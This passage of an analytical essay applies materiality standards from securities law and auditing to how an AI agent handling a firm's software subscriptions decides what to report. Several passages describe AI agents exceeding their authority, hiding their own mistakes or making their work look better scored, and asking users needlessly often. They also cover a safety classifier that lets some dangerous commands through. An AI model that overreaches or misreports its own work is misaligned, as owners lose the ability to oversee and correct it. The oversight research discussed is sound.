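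The Council of Institutional Investors doubts that length is the real problem. Its letter quotes Bill Foster, a member of Congress, who told Atkins that an AI system could find one crucial footnote in a thousand pages that no person would read. By the same argument, the software agent could record everything and the owner could have a second AI system read the record, but she would then need a rule for what the second system should tell her.

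An overlay on Regulation S-K would not necessarily change which events trigger a Form 8-K, because the form has its own list. It could affect the details companies include under items that refer to the regulation, such as the one on changes of auditor.

The CHRO Association's *SEC's Proxy Overhaul Comes in Waves* (2026) predicted a major proposal in the autumn. On November 13 the SEC (2026) proposed new rules on executive pay, which are open for public comment. They would remove a list of 15 example topics from the section where companies explain their pay decisions and require companies to address only three. The SEC had not proposed an overlay for all of Regulation S-K by early December.

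The SEC's pay proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), would amend Form 8-K. Some 8-K entries apply to a company's "named executive officers", usually five or more people. The proposal would normally reduce this group to the chief executive and the chief financial officer. A company might then no longer have to file an 8-K when a highly paid division head leaves, although Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) points out that it may have other reasons to announce the departure.

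The firm also expects companies to need more judgment about what is material, and it advises them to document how they decide. Regulators and plaintiffs may focus less on formatting mistakes and more on material omissions. A standard can therefore shorten a company's disclosures while adding to its work.

### A list for the subscriptions agent

Suppose the owner of the 40-person firm gives her agent a list of five events to report within one business day:

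- A supplier changes where it stores the firm's data or who has access to them.
- A supplier discloses a security breach.
- A supplier announces that it will withdraw a product the firm uses.
- A supplier raises the price of a contract by 5% or more.
- The agent misses a deadline, pays the wrong amount or exceeds its authority.

The list covers only two of the month's six matters, the data move and the missed cancellation. It rightly omits the refunded $60. The $1,600 price rise is 4%, just below the list's threshold, and the owner could have included it by setting a slightly lower one. Omitting the possible withdrawal is more serious. The agent has found a 5% risk, but the list covers announcements and the supplier hasn't made one. The list also omits the renewal with the disliked supplier, because the owner didn't think to include suppliers she had complained about.

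She could combine the list with a materiality standard in two ways. She could let the agent leave out a listed event that it considers immaterial. She could also add a general clause requiring the agent to report anything else that a sensible owner in her position, with the wishes she has expressed, would probably consider important.

| Matter | List alone | List with an overlay | List with a general clause |
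|---|---|---|---|
| $60 overcharge, refunded | No report | No report | No report |
| $1,600 price rise | No report | No report | Mentioned with the withdrawal risk |
| Data moving abroad | Report | Report if the agent thinks it material | Report |
| 5% chance of withdrawal | No report | No report | Report |
| $900 missed cancellation | Report | Report if the agent thinks it material | Report |
| Renewal with disliked supplier | No report | No report | Report before signing |

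The materiality overlay gives the owner no additional information, and it lets the agent decide whether its own mistake was important, which is the decision she most wanted to take away from it. An overlay makes more sense for a public company, which must meet hundreds of disclosure requirements written for businesses of every kind. The owner chose her five entries for her own firm and can delete any that produces too many reports.

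The general clause fills the serious gaps in the list by requiring the agent to report the possible withdrawal and the disliked supplier. The agent would naturally mention the price rise in its warning about the same product. It may still misjudge what falls under the clause, but it can't use the clause to avoid reporting a listed event.

The clause has to be compulsory, unlike Item 8.01, or the agent could stay silent about the withdrawal risk without breaking any instruction. The owner should also tell the agent that the five entries are examples of what matters to her, not a complete list. Otherwise the agent might reasonably conclude that she had chosen never to hear about price rises below 5%, even when the product itself was at risk.

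An agent needs some understanding to recognise even the listed events. A supplier that is moving a customer's data abroad may send a notice titled "Updates to our list of sub-processors", with a link to a table in which a company in Singapore has replaced one in Ohio. The supplier is unlikely to state outright that the data is moving, so the agent has to open the link, compare the two versions of the table and recognise the first event on its list.

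## Graded thresholds, as in auditing

An agent that has recognised a data move still has to decide how to tell the owner. It could interrupt her today or add a line to a monthly summary. The list of five events gives them all the same deadline and leaves out everything else. Auditors, who may find hundreds of errors in a company's accounts, sort them into several levels and treat each level differently.

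### The auditor's levels

Auditors of American public companies follow standards from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Many other countries adopt the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs). ISA 320 covers setting materiality levels, and its Australian version is the AUASB's *Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2023). ISA 450 covers dealing with the errors an auditor finds, and its New Zealand version is the XRB's *Evaluation of Misstatements Identified during the Audit* (2011).

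An auditor begins with overall materiality, the size at which errors in the accounts as a whole could influence readers' decisions. The PCAOB takes its definition of materiality from *TSC*, which sets no numerical threshold, but its standard AS 2105 requires the auditor to choose a specific amount. The auditor then sets lower levels for sensitive items, such as deals between the company and its directors. Performance materiality, which American auditors call tolerable misstatement, is a working threshold below overall materiality. The lowest threshold is the clearly trivial line, below which the auditor need not record an error.

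"Clearly trivial" is a much lower threshold than "immaterial". Under the PCAOB's *AS 2810* (2010), errors are clearly trivial only if they are inconsequential both individually and together, whether judged by size, nature or circumstances. An auditor who is unsure must treat the error as not trivial.

*Materiality in the audit of financial statements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), uses the example of a company with revenue of £13.6 million. Overall materiality is £140,000, performance materiality is £90,000 and the clearly trivial threshold is £7,000, but materiality for transactions with individuals connected to the company is only £5,000. A £6,000 error in a payment to a director could therefore be material, while the auditor wouldn't normally record an error of that size in the electricity bill.

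What the auditor does next depends on the size of the error and on whether the company's management corrects it:

| Error | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| Clearly trivial | Need not record it |
| Anything larger | Records it, adds it to the others, tells management and asks for a correction |
| Management does not correct it | Tells the board or audit committee how it might affect the audit opinion |
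| Uncorrected and material, alone or with others | Gives a qualified opinion (the accounts are fair except for a stated problem) or an adverse one (they are not fair) |

Managers therefore hear about errors far too small to affect the published opinion. In ICAEW's example, the auditor tells them about anything above £7,000, a twentieth of overall materiality. Managers can easily fix a small error, and if nobody fixes it, it may add to next year's errors. In this respect, the owner of the software budget is more like a manager than an outside investor, which is another reason for a lower threshold in private reports. When many small errors remain uncorrected, the XRB standard lets the auditor give the board only their number and total amount.

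### Why the working threshold is lower, and why it moves

Suppose overall materiality is $20,000. An auditor who looked only for errors of that size could miss two of $12,000 each, which together would make the accounts materially wrong. The AUASB standard calls this aggregation risk, the probability that uncorrected and undetected errors together exceed overall materiality. A lower working threshold makes the auditor test more and leaves a margin for errors the tests miss.

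Performance materiality mainly determines where the auditor looks. In another ICAEW illustration, it is £105,000 and overall materiality is £140,000. The auditor might leave a £90,000 balance of prepaid expenses unexamined, compare a £120,000 balance with what she expected, and check individual transactions in a £250,000 balance. Firms usually set performance materiality at 75% of overall materiality for a low-risk client and as low as 50% for a high-risk one, so weak controls lower a company's threshold.

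Auditors revise these figures because they are often based on forecasts. If profits turn out much lower than expected, or the company sells a large part of its business, an error that first looked harmless may later matter. ISA 450 requires the auditor to check overall materiality against the actual results before deciding whether the uncorrected errors are acceptable. The auditor must also reconsider the audit plan when the running total of errors approaches overall materiality, since undiscovered errors could then push the total above it.

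### The levels for a software budget

Applied to the subscriptions case, the usual percentages give:

- Overall materiality: 5% × $400,000 = $20,000
- Working threshold: 75% × $20,000 = $15,000
- Clearly trivial line: 5% × $20,000 = $1,000

These percentages are common practice, not requirements. ISA 320 gives 5% of pre-tax profit only as an example for a manufacturer. The other two figures come from ICAEW's account of what firms do, and both are at the top of the usual range. Auditors measure errors, but a price rise isn't an error, so the agent can instead count any cost the owner didn't approve in the budget.

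| Matter | Amount | Level by amount alone |
|---|---|---|
| Overcharge, refunded | $60 | Clearly trivial |
| Price rise | $1,600 | Record and add up |
| Data moving abroad | None | None |
| Possible withdrawal | $150,000 possible, $7,500 expected | Above overall materiality, or record and add up |
| Missed cancellation | $900 | Clearly trivial |
| Renewal with disliked supplier | None | None |

The possible withdrawal is seven and a half times overall materiality if the agent counts the full loss, but only half the working threshold if it counts the expected loss. Auditing offers limited help in choosing between these measures, because most of the errors an auditor adds up are already in the accounts. The nearest example in AS 2810 is a small illegal payment, which can be material if there is a "reasonable possibility" that it will lead to a material liability. That test uses the full size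 of the possible loss but requires a minimum likelihood.

The owner could likewise have the agent classify each risk by its possible loss, provided the chance is above some floor, say 2%, and use expected losses only in the running total. The firm will lose either nothing or $150,000 from a possible withdrawal, not the expected $7,500, and she may want to prepare for the larger loss. Without the floor, the agent would have to warn her that any of her suppliers might go bankrupt, however unlikely that is.

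Whether the data move and the missed cancellation are material depends on qualitative factors, which are features other than size that can make a small matter material. The PCAOB's list includes the effect on a company's compliance with its contracts, which covers a promise to a client about where its records will stay. The list also includes conflicts of interest and errors that raise managers' pay. An agent that decides whether its own $900 mistake is worth mentioning has a similar conflict of interest, so the mistake isn't clearly trivial even though it is below $1,000.

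The auditor's approach is a poor fit for the case of the disliked supplier. Under ISA 320, auditors consider the needs of the accounts' users as a group and ignore those particular to any one user. The agent would have to take the owner's remark into account under the agency-law duty instead.

### A reporting scheme

An owner could turn the auditor's levels into four treatments:

| Treatment | When the agent uses it | This month |
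|---|---|---|
| Log only | The matter is clearly trivial in both amount and nature | $60 overcharge |
| Monthly digest | The matter is not trivial, but it can wait | $1,600 price rise; $900 missed cancellation, on its own line |
| Prompt notice | One matter or the running total reaches $15,000, or the nature of the matter makes waiting harmful | Data move; possible withdrawal |
| Stop and consult | The next step is hard to undo, and either more than $20,000 is at stake or the choice belongs to the owner | Renewal with disliked supplier |

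The agent would record even trivial matters, since adding a line to a log takes almost no resources. The owner never needs to read the log, but a second program could search it for patterns, such as a supplier that overcharges by $60 every month.

Size mostly determines how soon the agent tells the owner, while reversibility and authority determine whether it waits for her answer. Auditors don't have to choose between acting and waiting because they don't run the company. The possible withdrawal could become a reason for the agent to stop. For example, if the $40,000 contract came up for renewal before the owner replied to the warning, the agent should wait for her decision.

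The scheme's main advantage is that the agent can put most matters in a digest instead of omitting them or interrupting the owner. The $1,600 price rise was a close call under the reasonable-investor test, but the agent can include it in the digest without settling the question, because one more line takes the owner a few seconds to read. Misjudgments also do less damage. If the agent puts a matter one level too low, the owner usually hears about it a few weeks late, whereas under a rule with only two outcomes she might never hear about it.

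The running total can also catch price rises that are too small for the other rules to flag individually. Suppose the firm's whole budget consists of ten contracts at $40,000 each, and every supplier raises its price by 4%. The list in the last section had a 5% threshold for price rises, so the agent would report none of them. Together they cost $16,000, which is enough for a prompt notice. The agent shouldn't subtract savings from this total, because a good deal with one supplier doesn't make an overpayment to another unimportant. Similarly, under ISA 450, a material overstatement of revenue remains material even if an equal overstatement of expenses leaves profit unchanged.

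An owner can tighten the scheme by lowering its thresholds. After the missed cancellation, she might treat the agent as an auditor treats a company with weak controls and cut the working threshold to 50% of overall materiality, or $10,000. ICAEW also recommends a clearly trivial line near the bottom of the range for a company with a history of many errors. At 1% of overall materiality, the line would be $200, and the next $900 mistake would exceed it on amount alone.

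### Where the numbers mislead

The thresholds depend heavily on which defensible base the auditor chooses. The company in ICAEW's example made a pre-tax profit of £161,000, so 5% of profit would have given overall materiality of about £8,000. The auditor used revenue instead and arrived at £140,000, which is about seventeen times as much and equal to 87% of the year's profit. The auditor chose revenue because profit had fluctuated while the size of the business hardly changed, and because an £8,000 threshold would have required an enormous amount of testing.

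The owner has a similar problem. Her software budget is a kind of expense, and ISA 320's example for expenses is 1%, for a not-for-profit organisation. That would give her overall materiality of $4,000, a working threshold of $3,000 and a clearly trivial line of $200. The agent would then have to notify her promptly of the possible withdrawal, even at its expected loss of $7,500. She would probably do better to set overall materiality at the smallest unexpected cost that would make her change her plans, whatever percentage that is.

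A threshold based on a single figure may also be wrong for part of the budget. ICAEW describes a pension scheme with £1 million of investments and £250,000 a year of contributions. Any sensible percentage of the investments would be too large a threshold for checking the contributions, so the auditor sets a lower one for them. The owner could likewise set a lower threshold for a small contract that her payroll depends on.

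Exact figures can make a threshold look more meaningful than it is. *Auditors' Perspectives* (Frick, Potter and Davern, 2023) describes an experiment with 42 auditors that used a fictional maker of coffee machines, which had overstated its wage costs. The correction reduced them from $257.3 million to $252.4 million, a change of 1.9%, well below a typical 5% threshold. But wages had been $254.0 million the year before, so the correction turned an increase into a decrease. An investor who follows the trend might care about that, and a rule based on the size of the correction would not flag it.

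Telling the owner the thresholds may not help her much either. Christensen, Eilifsen and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of audit materiality disclosures on investors’ decision making*, asked 246 professional investors to evaluate a company whose auditor disclosed a materiality threshold of 4% or 10% of pre-tax income, or disclosed none. Disclosure had no effect on their decisions overall. Investors were slightly more willing to invest additional money at 10% than at 4%, although a higher threshold normally means a less thorough audit. In two follow-up experiments with 91 investors, fewer than one in ten answered correctly when asked how materiality relates to the auditor's effort and the risk of error. An owner who agrees to a "$15,000 working threshold" may understand it no better. The agent could show her which of last month's matters the threshold would have kept out of her inbox, and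 let her adjust the amount.

A more serious weakness is that thresholds based on amount don't work well for matters without a price. Judged by amount alone, only the overcharge and the price rise were clearly at the right level. The withdrawal fit two possible levels, the missed cancellation was at the wrong one, and the data move and the disliked supplier had none. Auditors have the same difficulty with errors that are material only because of their nature. The PCAOB accepts that designing tests for these errors is ordinarily impractical, so an auditor has to stay alert for them while looking for other things. An agent that reads every supplier notice has a better chance of finding such matters, but it still needs a list or a standard of importance to recognise them. It also can't add them up. ISA 450 requires auditors to consider such errors together, but gives no formula for doing so.

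An agent's errors are also more likely to share a cause than those of a team of clerks, who make different mistakes on different days. Suppose the firm has 30 contracts, each with a 5% chance of a $900 missed cancellation. The expected loss is 30 × 5% × $900 = $1,350. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of losing more than $15,000 is practically zero, because the firm would have to miss at least 17 cancellations. But if the agent has a 5% chance of misreading the date format used in all 30 contracts, the firm has a 5% chance of losing $27,000, even though the expected loss is still $1,350.

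Auditing standards address part of this problem. Under AS 2810, the auditor can't assume that an error is isolated, and under ISA 450, a mistaken assumption that a company has applied widely is evidence of further errors. When auditors find errors in a sample, they estimate the errors in the items they didn't test. In one of ICAEW's examples, errors of £1,290 in a £474,000 sample imply another £9,895 in the remaining £3.6 million. An agent that misses a cancellation date should therefore find out why before it chooses a level. If it misread the date format, it should check the other 29 contracts and classify the mistake by what all of them could cost. A $900 loss would then justify a prompt notice.

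The same fault may affect other firms that use the same model. If it costs 10,000 firms $900 each, the total is $9 million, yet each firm's loss falls below its $1,000 threshold. When a company has several locations, the PCAOB requires auditors to set a working threshold at each one that is low enough to stop company-wide errors from adding up unnoticed. No single customer can track an AI agent's errors across firms this way, so the developer would have to keep its own running total.

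## Whether reporting too much defeats its purpose

In *TSC v. Northway*, the U.S. Supreme Court concluded that a rule close to requiring companies to report everything would do shareholders more harm than good. An owner might face the same problem if she removes the thresholds and has her agent report everything because she worries about missing something.

### The avalanche argument

The Court was explaining why companies shouldn't have to disclose every fact that a shareholder *might* consider important. Under such a low threshold, a company could be liable for leaving out almost anything. Because the damages can be enormous and another paragraph in a proxy statement costs very little, managers would protect themselves by including everything and "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". The shareholders would then have more to read and would vote less wisely.

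The argument combines a claim about writers with a claim about readers, and the Court cited no evidence for either. Simple arithmetic supports the first claim, that writers report too much when the law punishes only omissions. Suppose a company's lawyer sees one chance in a thousand that leaving out a fact will lead to damages of $10 million. The expected loss is $10,000, while a paragraph disclosing the fact might cost $500 to draft. The company will include the paragraph, because it doesn't pay for the time that thousands of shareholders spend reading it.

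An AI agent would have the same incentive if its developer penalised it only for omissions. Let *M* be the penalty for staying silent about something the principal needed to know, and *N* the penalty for a needless report. The agent does best to report whenever the chance that she needs to know is above

N / (M + N).

This is the same trade-off as in *PRISM*. If the agent incurs no penalty for a needless report, its threshold is zero and it reports everything.

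The claim about readers is less obvious. Extra information hurts an owner only if she has to read a report to find out that she could have skipped it. Suppose five matters are important this month. If one agent sends ten reports that cover four of them, and the owner reads nine in ten reports carefully, she can expect to take in 3.6 important matters. If another agent sends a hundred reports that cover all five, but she reads only four in ten carefully, she can expect to take in two. If she could keep reading eight in ten carefully, she could expect to take in four and would be better off with more reports. So the claim depends on how fast her attention falls as the number of reports grows, and the Court had no data on that.

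*Basic v. Levinson* limits the argument. When the company objected that news of merger talks could mislead investors, the U.S. Supreme Court answered that Congress had chosen disclosure over "paternalistic withholding of accurate information". The materiality requirement filters out facts that a reasonable investor would find useless even in combination with others. A company can't use it to justify withholding a significant fact that investors might misunderstand. Under the same standard, an agent may not hide the 5% chance of a product withdrawal on the grounds that the owner might panic.

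### Investors and long filings

Research on investors gives some support to the claim about readers. Miller (2010), in *The Effects of Reporting Complexity on Small and Large Investor Trading*, found less trading around longer and harder-to-read annual reports, mainly because small investors traded less. Complicated businesses also need longer reports, so length may not be the only cause.

In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) compared companies' regular filings with their earlier ones. Companies mostly repeat the previous text, and those that changed it tended to have worse share returns over the following months. Share prices hardly moved when the changed filings came out. Investors had apparently overlooked significant news in public documents, although a fairly simple computer comparison of the old and new texts would have flagged it.

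Lerman and Livnat's study of Form 8-K, by contrast, suggests that investors kept paying attention after the SEC lengthened the list of reportable events in 2004. An 8-K is usually short and concerns a particular event, so a reader can quickly see whether it interests her. The difference suggests that how information is arranged matters as well as how much there is. None of these studies directly tested the Court's assumption by removing the trivial material from a filing and checking whether investors then made better decisions.

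### What happens when an agent asks too often

AI agents provide more direct evidence, because software records how people respond to each request. Many agents ask the user to allow or deny a risky step before taking it. After many harmless requests, users start approving without reading, a habit engineers call approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests to take a particular action. This figure alone is weak evidence that users approve requests without reading them carefully, because careful users would also approve 97% if 97% were harmless. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. The article also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the action requests.

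To see whether people were reading, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that reviews an agent's actions and blocks the dangerous ones. The published totals imply the following breakdown:

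| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89.0%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, so using both would have stopped 89.6%.

The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as they went on, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like fatigue, although if the fastest workers also saw the most requests, their haste could explain part of the drop. Even early on, before they had much time to tire, testers approved more than four in five of the dangerous commands. They may have brought a habit of approving requests from their ordinary work, or they may not have understood what they were approving. Either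 way, sending fewer requests would solve only part of the problem.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the results when it announced that the classifier would become the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone whose files were at risk. The classifier also let 11% of the dangerous commands through, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out in a comment on the study, though he agreed that people can't safely approve actions every few steps. He also asked for independent confirmation of the company's further claim that the system resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

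Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a harder test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, usually because it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic accepts that the classifier may make things worse for someone who actually checks every action.

### Evidence from outside the company

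In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) ran an independent experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions.

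One group had to approve or block each of 18 actions. For a second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven excessive ones. The second group blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, compared with 59.6% in the first group, a difference small enough to be chance. There was no sign that people read ten requests more carefully than 18.

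A third group set standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for reading private data, spending, sending and deleting. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions, and they blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions.

Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anybody. Some participants may also have wanted the extra help, since 30 of the 34 people in the first group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. But participants still refused far more often than Anthropic's testers did. Yan's requests stated in plain language what the assistant would do and what data, recipient or amount it involved, whereas the testers had to understand a command. The tasks and the people also differed, so the higher refusal rate can't be attributed to wording alone.

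Other evidence suggests that wording does matter. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file problems caused by agents. Poor review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a user who carefully reads `python3 setup.py` still doesn't know what the script contains.

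Reviewers' habits also change over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, across 11,429 reviews. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on particular lines fell by 22% from their first reviews to their last. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient. However, the study did not measure the code's quality, and if it improved, approving more of it with fewer comments may have been sensible.

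Knowing about the risks of agents doesn't seem to make developers review their actions more closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, 64% of whom often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was 70% among those who had heard of security or privacy problems involving agents and 43% among those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much the developers used agents. The answers are self-reported and the sample doesn't represent the whole profession, but the results give little reason to think that a warning to read carefully would work.

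### How often people want to hear from an agent

People who ignore constant requests may still want an agent to consult them on some decisions. In the same survey, 65% of the developers wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to stop when their instructions were ambiguous. In most of these cases, the choice belongs to the principal or a mistake would be serious.

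Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, compared checking an agent's work only at the end with checking it at points that a mathematical model selected. Their model minimises the total time that the user can expect to spend confirming steps, finding mistakes, correcting them and redoing the work that followed. In an experiment with 48 people, 81% preferred the intermediate checks, and tasks took 13.54% less time. An unreliable agent needs more of these checks than a reliable one, so the best interval will lengthen as agents improve. Even in the preliminary interviews, when the agents made many mistakes, one participant said he would rather do a task himself than check every step. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* similarly recommends occasional check-ins at milestones and ambiguities. (*Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) compares how people explain long projects to human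 and AI collaborators.)

Experienced users of Claude Code seem to have arrived at a version of this themselves. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users. They had partly replaced approving with watching. That is reasonable for a programmer who is already at the screen, but the owner of the software budget hired an agent so that she wouldn't have to watch.

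### From prompts and filings to an agent's reports

A principal can leave a report unread, but she has to answer an approval request before the agent will continue. If she wants the work finished, she has a reason to click "allow" that doesn't apply to reports. The experiments on approvals are therefore good evidence about consulting but weaker evidence about reporting, and they may exaggerate how carelessly people would read a monthly summary. Yet an unread report is harder to detect than a careless click, because the agent keeps working when the principal ignores the report.

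Investors have help that a principal lacks. Analysts and their software read company filings, and in *Basic* the Supreme Court relied on the idea that share prices reflect most public information. A shareholder who never opens an annual report can still benefit from that reading, though *Lazy Prices* suggests the benefit is imperfect. The owner of a 40-person firm may be the only person who reads her agent's reports. Too much reporting would therefore hurt her more than it hurts a shareholder, which offsets some of the reasons for giving private reports a lower threshold than public ones.

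An AI agent's developer may fear liability and instruct the agent to confirm everything. Training can also make an agent ask too much, as it did for a model in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' household experiment that had learned to ask clarifying questions. This isn't inevitable, since another model in the same study rarely asked at all. But little else limits how much an agent reports, because it can write a thousand notices for almost nothing, whereas a company has to pay someone to draft each paragraph of a filing.

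### What the evidence favours

The case for fewer, larger decisions is fairly strong. Users reject plans far more often than single actions, and Zhou and colleagues found that well-placed checks save time. The 39% rejection rate may overstate the benefit, because users often reject a plan just to ask for changes. Larger decisions can also become routine, as Yu and colleagues' reviewers may show. A plan also can't cover events nobody foresaw, such as a supplier's decision to move data abroad halfway through the year.

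Automated screening has the best results for dangerous commands. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a review of how agents obtain approval, found no commercial product that screened actions by risk. Three months later, Anthropic made such a system the default for most Claude Code plans. In the company's earlier test on 10,000 ordinary actions, the system's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%, so screening need not cause many new interruptions.

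In Yan's experiment, the model picked out every excessive action, but users then approved 46% of them, which shows the limit of screening when a person makes the final decision. A screen works better if it can block the clearest dangers by itself and if the remaining requests state the consequences in words the principal understands. Reports are also harder to screen than commands. Deleting a production database is dangerous in almost any company, but whether a data move matters depends on what the firm has promised its clients.

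The case for digests and ranking rests more on reasoning than on experiments. Ranking puts the most important matter first, so the owner can stop reading when the items no longer interest her, and the rest of the list does little harm. A digest replaces many interruptions with one. Neither is safe when a matter can't wait or the agent ranks badly, so the owner should be able to see the complete log.

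An agent should be careful about what it infers when its principal stops responding. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about permission requests. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and shouldn't count as a stable preference. Silence is also ambiguous. If the owner ignores ten notices about price rises, she may not care about prices, or she may have stopped reading the notices. If the agent assumes she doesn't care, it will drop the eleventh notice, which might be the one she needed. It should instead ask her once whether to change the threshold for notifying her.

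In the subscriptions case, suppose the agent had to ask the owner to approve every payment, renewal and cancellation. By the time it reached the disliked supplier, she might have approved 50 ordinary requests, and would probably approve that one too. She would be much more likely to notice the request if it were the only one that month, named the supplier and reminded her of what she had said.

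## Whether the one who reports can be trusted to judge importance

An agent that sends its principal fewer reports has to choose what to leave out, and it could leave out its own mistakes. Company managers make a similar choice when they decide whether an error in their accounts is large enough to matter. In the 1990s, some of them used this discretion to make small errors on purpose.

### Deliberate errors below the line

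Many companies and auditors followed a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5% was immaterial, unless it involved something as serious as theft by senior managers. In *The "Numbers Game"*, a speech he gave as SEC chairman, Levitt (1998) complained that some companies deliberately recorded errors just within a percentage ceiling. When asked about these errors, managers or auditors replied, "It doesn't matter. It's immaterial."

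Levitt asked why companies worked so hard to create these errors if they were too small to matter. He answered that a very small error can push earnings above stock analysts' forecast. He had read of one large company that missed its forecast by a penny a share and lost more than 6% of its stock value in a day. Another company used a ceiling of 6% of earnings to justify an error even after its auditors told it the error was significant.

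Levitt asked his staff to write guidance, which became the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (SAB 99, 1999). In its opening example, several errors together overstate a company's net income by 4% and its earnings per share by two cents. No single item is wrong by more than 5%, so the managers and the auditor conclude that the errors are immaterial. The SEC staff says they can't assume this. They may use 5% to form a preliminary view that a smaller error is unlikely to matter, but they must then consider all the relevant circumstances.

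If two cents is 4% of earnings per share, the correct figure is about 50 cents and the company has reported 52. If analysts had forecast 51 cents, the error would make a disappointing year look like a good one. If they had forecast 40 cents, the same error would probably interest investors much less.

### The nine factors

SAB 99 lists nine qualitative factors that can make a small error material, though the SEC staff did not intend the list to be complete. Each has a fairly natural equivalent for an AI agent deciding whether to leave something out of a report.

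| Factor in SAB 99 | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|
| The item can be measured precisely, or is an estimate with little imprecision | The agent can check the matter exactly, as with a date or a payment |
| The error masks a change in earnings or another trend | The omission hides falling test results or a growing number of missed dates |
| It hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts | It hides a failure to meet a target the principal set |
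| It changes a loss into income, or the reverse | It makes a failed task look finished, or an overspent budget look balanced |
| It concerns a part of the business that plays a significant role | It concerns a product or client the principal depends on |
| It affects compliance with regulations | It affects the principal's legal obligations |
| It affects compliance with loan terms or other contracts | It affects a promise the principal made to a client or supplier |
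| It increases management's compensation | It improves how the agent's work is scored |
| It conceals an unlawful transaction | It conceals an unlawful act, or one the agent had no authority to take |

The measurement factor exists because honest estimates vary. A company that estimates the cost of a lawsuit may easily be 4% out, but it should know how much it owes its suppliers. Likewise, an agent's poor forecast of next year's prices is more excusable than a wrong payment date.

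Managers must judge each error separately before judging them together. As in auditing, a material error stays material even if another error cancels its effect on profit. The SEC staff also call for particular care when a company offsets an exact figure with an estimate. Without such care, an agent could offset a $900 loss by claiming that its negotiations had saved "about $1,000". Small errors that recur for several years can add up to a material one.

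The bulletin's discussion of deliberate errors answers Levitt's question about why companies bother to make them. Intent doesn't make an error material, but it can be strong evidence of materiality. Managers who alter earnings by a penny presumably expect investors to care about the penny, so they can't easily argue afterwards that no reasonable investor would. The staff also thought investors would want to know about the practice itself, since it lets managers choose any earnings figure within a margin.

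A deliberate error may be illegal even when it is immaterial. A separate law requires public companies to keep books that are accurate "in reasonable detail", and the SEC staff doubted that it could ever be reasonable to leave known errors in the books to manage earnings. They were more forgiving of ordinary clerical errors. Companies do not have to spend large amounts correcting small mistakes, but if a correction is quick and cheap, failing to make it is unlikely to be reasonable.

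### Objections to the bulletin

SAB 99 is staff guidance without the Commission's official approval, although the staff who review companies' filings follow it. Lynn Turner, then the SEC's chief accountant, said in *Commission Staff Issues Accounting Bulletin Addressing the Concept of Materiality* (1999) that the bulletin introduced nothing new but was a needed reminder.

The main criticism of the test is that it leaves companies uncertain. Fang and Jacobs (2000), in *Clarifying and protecting materiality standards in financial statements*, accepted that qualitative judgments are sometimes necessary but called the test "almost purely subjective". Akin Gump's *Coming to Terms with Materiality Judgments for SEC Financial Statements* (2022) still found that the SEC's attention had not necessarily produced the clarity companies wanted. Turner's reply addresses only whether the test was new. The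 bulletin gives the nine factors no weights, so two honest managers can agree on every factor and still reach different conclusions. But the list makes a biased conclusion harder to defend, because a manager who calls an error immaterial can expect to be asked whether it raised her bonus.

Applying nine factors to every small error also takes time. The SEC staff seems to have been optimistic in maintaining that SAB 99 should not make record-keeping or audits more expensive because it didn't change existing law. Acito, Burks and Johnson, in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, read the explanations that companies sent to the SEC when it questioned their judgments, and found that these were typically five to ten manuscript pages long. The SEC asked for an explanation of only about 4% of the errors in the paper's data, so the average error probably gets much less attention. Time is a weaker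 objection for an AI agent, which can check nine factors in seconds.

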